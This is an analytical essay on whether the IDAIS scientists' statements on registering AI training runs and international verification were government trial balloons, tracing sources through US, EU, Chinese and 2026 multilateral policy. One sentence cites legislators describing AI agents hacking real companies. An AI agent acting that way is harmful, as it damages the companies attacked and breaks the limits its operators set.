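Several signatories worked closely with governments. Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, the chairman and the director of the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both signed the Beijing statement, which called for registering training runs. So did Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who later signed in Venice and Shanghai too. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists all the Shanghai signatories, including two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

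Singapore's government was even more closely involved. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the agency that regulates the country's media and telecommunications, signed in Venice, as did the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Because serving officials signed, that meeting was arguably Track 1.5.

The Chinese signatories Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao later took on a more formal role as leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs advanced AI. These people could have taken an idea from a ministry to an IDAIS meeting and brought back the reaction, but that doesn't show that anyone asked them to.

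According to the organisers, the ideas went from the scientists to officials. In Beijing, the scientists worked out their statement on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice, policymakers joined on the second day and received the text, and in Shanghai the scientists took theirs to senior officials after the technical discussions. This is the reverse of a trial balloon, since the scientists presented their own idea to officials and heard the reaction themselves.

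The enthusiasm is hard to interpret because the organisers do not identify the officials or say which parts of the statement they liked. The statement also proposed that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and an official could warmly agree with that without having an opinion on registration. The officials were also meeting some of the most famous computer scientists in the world, and could encourage them without committing to anything.

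*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who helped convene the dialogues, as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a "critical and credible source of references" when writing policy. He names no policy and has an obvious interest in the dialogues' success. If he is right, officials found the texts useful after publication, as they might any expert report.

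The Shanghai dialogue gave officials their best opportunity to influence a text. *Special Edition*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, reports that the scientists signed the text on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, where China also released an action plan on global AI governance. Chinese officials very likely knew about the dialogue beforehand and could have asked to add or remove a sentence. But China openly proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the same conference, so officials could learn what foreigners thought of an international body from the responses to that proposal.

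The organisers do not mention any official suggesting or approving wording in advance. This is weak evidence that none did, since the organisers would have had little reason to disclose any involvement and might not have known about it. For example, a Chinese ministry could have spoken to only one signatory.

### Where the ideas came from

Researchers had already published the idea of registration, which is a better reason to doubt that officials supplied it. The guide for organisers by Guest and colleagues and the first IDAIS statement are both dated October 31, 2023. Fynn Heide, one of the guide's three authors, also signed the statement and now directs the Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues.

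The guide sets out a plan whose parts depend on one another. A developer would need a licence from its national regulator before training a highly capable model. To get one, it would have to protect the model from theft and let outsiders evaluate it before release. The regulator would also track who owned large clusters of chips, so it would know where to look for unauthorised training if a company with a great deal of computing power never applied for a licence. The guide acknowledges that most of this plan comes from two research papers from 2023.

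The scientists at Ditchley Park made similar but milder recommendations, asking for registration where the guide had suggested licensing. They also wanted monitoring of large data centres and independent audits. Some of them may have thought licensing went too far, or registration may have been what everyone could sign. The overlap in subject, date and people is enough to explain the text without assuming an official was behind it.

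The international audit in the Beijing statement also has a likely academic source. In 2023 Trager and several colleagues published a paper on certifying jurisdictions. IAPS cites the paper in its list of Track II topics. Trager could have brought the idea to Beijing himself.

That list, from May 2024, was meant to identify subjects that Americans and Chinese could discuss without leaking sensitive information, because the researchers expected policymakers to worry about leaks. They considered institutions modelled on the IAEA a relatively safe subject. People can discuss how an inspectorate might work without disclosing what any laboratory has achieved, even though the inspectors themselves would see a great deal. The researchers were choosing topics that officials would tolerate. Officials who had supplied the topics themselves would hardly have needed a published list to reassure them.

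### Advocacy or a test

The signatories wanted their views known, so their statements look like advocacy. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, CHAI's announcement of the first statement, Stuart Russell says that if developers cannot demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Guest and colleagues gave organisers a practical reason to publish. If developers in each country assume that the other side will ignore safety, they may neglect it too, and a joint text would show them that experts on both sides are worried. This works only if the public knows that the idea has supporters in both countries.

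But a signature shows only who put a proposal forward, not who first suggested it. If the paragraph on training runs came from a ministry, the ministry could disown it more easily after twenty or so eminent scientists had taken responsibility for it than if one anonymous delegate had presented it.

However, the ministry would have had trouble learning anything from the published text. A government's refusal to answer a foreign diplomat's question is informative, but governments usually ignore recommendations that scientists publish. Their silence may mean that they dislike the proposal, that they are indifferent to it, or that nobody in the right office has read it.

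The closed sessions would have been more useful. If a Chinese official had wanted to know whether Westerners would accept an international audit of domestic rules, a Chinese participant could have proposed it on the first morning in Beijing and had an answer by the evening. But the answer would have come from people like Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who were already campaigning for regulation and could not speak for the White House. This is the kind of loosely connected group described in the worked example, and Beijing would have learned little about American policy from its warm reaction.

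A test from the American side would have been more informative. Someone who suggested in Venice that states should verify one another's training runs could have seen how a former vice foreign minister and the director of a state-funded laboratory reacted. The best evidence of such a test would be successive drafts of the Venice statement, showing who proposed checks between states and who added "potentially". Any notes of what the proposer had discussed with officials beforehand would also help. If somebody proposed reciprocal visits to data centres and the Chinese participants refused, the final text would not show it.

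Some official approval probably did occur, because Chinese participants in Track II meetings need the Party's permission to attend, and employees of state institutes may well have needed it to sign. But a superior who checks a draft for anything embarrassing is vetting it. Calling the draft a trial balloon would require knowing that the superior also wanted to find out how Washington would react.

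### Domestic registration was already public policy

President Biden ordered domestic registration of AI training runs before the scientists had published anything, which contradicts the assumption among supporters of trial balloons that officials cannot safely propose such ideas. His executive order, signed on October 30, 2023, the day before the date on the first IDAIS statement, told the Commerce Department to make companies report any current or planned training of what it called dual-use foundation models. IAPS explains that these are models with many uses that could also perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, such as helping someone acquire biological weapons. Pending a technical definition, the reporting duty covered training runs above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also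 had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The American government had therefore announced a register of training runs and of clusters under the president's name. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Officials can evidently suffer politically for proposing registration, but the Biden administration thought the risk worth taking and did not need an academic to raise the idea first.

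The European Union went further and passed a law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025.

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. This is closer to licensing a product than to registering a training run, because a company can develop a model for its own use without filing. A Chinese official who favoured training-run registration could present it as an extension of existing practice.

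Americans have continued to propose such duties openly. In October 2026, while a government task force under Jay Clayton was shaping Washington's relationship with developers, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). State legislators have also publicly sponsored laws on frontier AI safety, and their *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as a "warning shot".

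An official might still want to test whether a rival would match a registration requirement. A government can impose one at home without asking anyone, but it may be more willing to do so if its rival will do the same. In 2023, an American official could have asked a traveller to find out whether Beijing would match the executive order, and she would have had no need to hide that Washington liked the idea.

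### Foreign access to laboratories

Telling one's own government about a training run is very different from letting foreigners check it. EU law partly combines the two. An American company that wants to sell a powerful model in Europe must notify the European Commission, a foreign authority, and the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model and request access to do so. The EU obtained this openly, by making it a condition of doing business there. The arrangement doesn't cover models that serve only military purposes, and it gives Chinese officials no access to American models.

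At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments treated testing as something each would do with its own developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that leaders of countries including the United States and Britain agreed with the main AI companies that collaborating with developers "within their countries" was important. A Chinese vice minister had signed a general declaration the day before, but China was absent from the discussion of testing and did not join that agreement, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*.

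By 2026 governments were publicly proposing international checks. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Another country had joined by the next day. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

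Those leaders tested the idea by asking one another. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, who answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports the exchange from Støre's side. Leaders who trust each other can do this without an intermediary, and a private refusal would not have harmed Støre. He could not have expected such a friendly reply from Beijing.

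The call resembles the Venice statement. Both mention an international body, verification and capability thresholds, and Singapore, whose officials signed in Venice, also joined the call. The scientists' idea may have reached the leaders, but the leaders could also have got it from many other public sources. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, noted that the call also echoed a global body that Anthropic had proposed. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued in the Financial Times for an "IAEA for AI", a forum under American leadership.

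Most of the countries that backed the call have little to lose from inspection, because few of them have companies that train the most advanced models. Norway can propose verification much as a country without nuclear weapons can propose disarmament. The governments that would have to open important laboratories to inspectors did not join the call.

France did join a narrower declaration in November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and to independent outside evaluation overseen by those authorities. Leading American developers thus publicly promised foreign governments that outsiders would examine their models, although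 the declaration does not create an international inspectorate.

Beijing has openly supported part of the idea for years. In October 2023, before the scientists met at Ditchley Park, the Chinese foreign ministry backed discussions at the United Nations "to establish an international institution to govern AI". In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on AI. None of the Chinese statements it quotes contains an offer to admit foreign inspectors. MIRI wanted to show that China would cooperate, so it would surely have included such an offer if it had known of one. Xi could have meant that each country would do the monitoring on its own territory.

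Chinese scholars have been more specific. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the Brookings dialogue, Dong Ting asks how independent checks could work without exposing "model weights or trade secrets". This is the first objection companies would raise, and Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work on it together. An official in Beijing could have encouraged the article to see how Americans would respond, but a specialist would think of the question without help.

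The American government currently has the least room to propose inspection. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that a White House adviser represented it at a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026 and spoke about adoption and economic growth. In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI during his visit to Shenzhen. An official in Washington who thought that American and Chinese inspectors should visit each other's data centres would contradict the president by saying so. She therefore has a much stronger motive to raise the idea through a retired colleague than the officials who wrote the 2023 reporting rule had. But she would be testing her own idea, not her government's, and would find it difficult to report even a warm answer from Beijing to her superiors.
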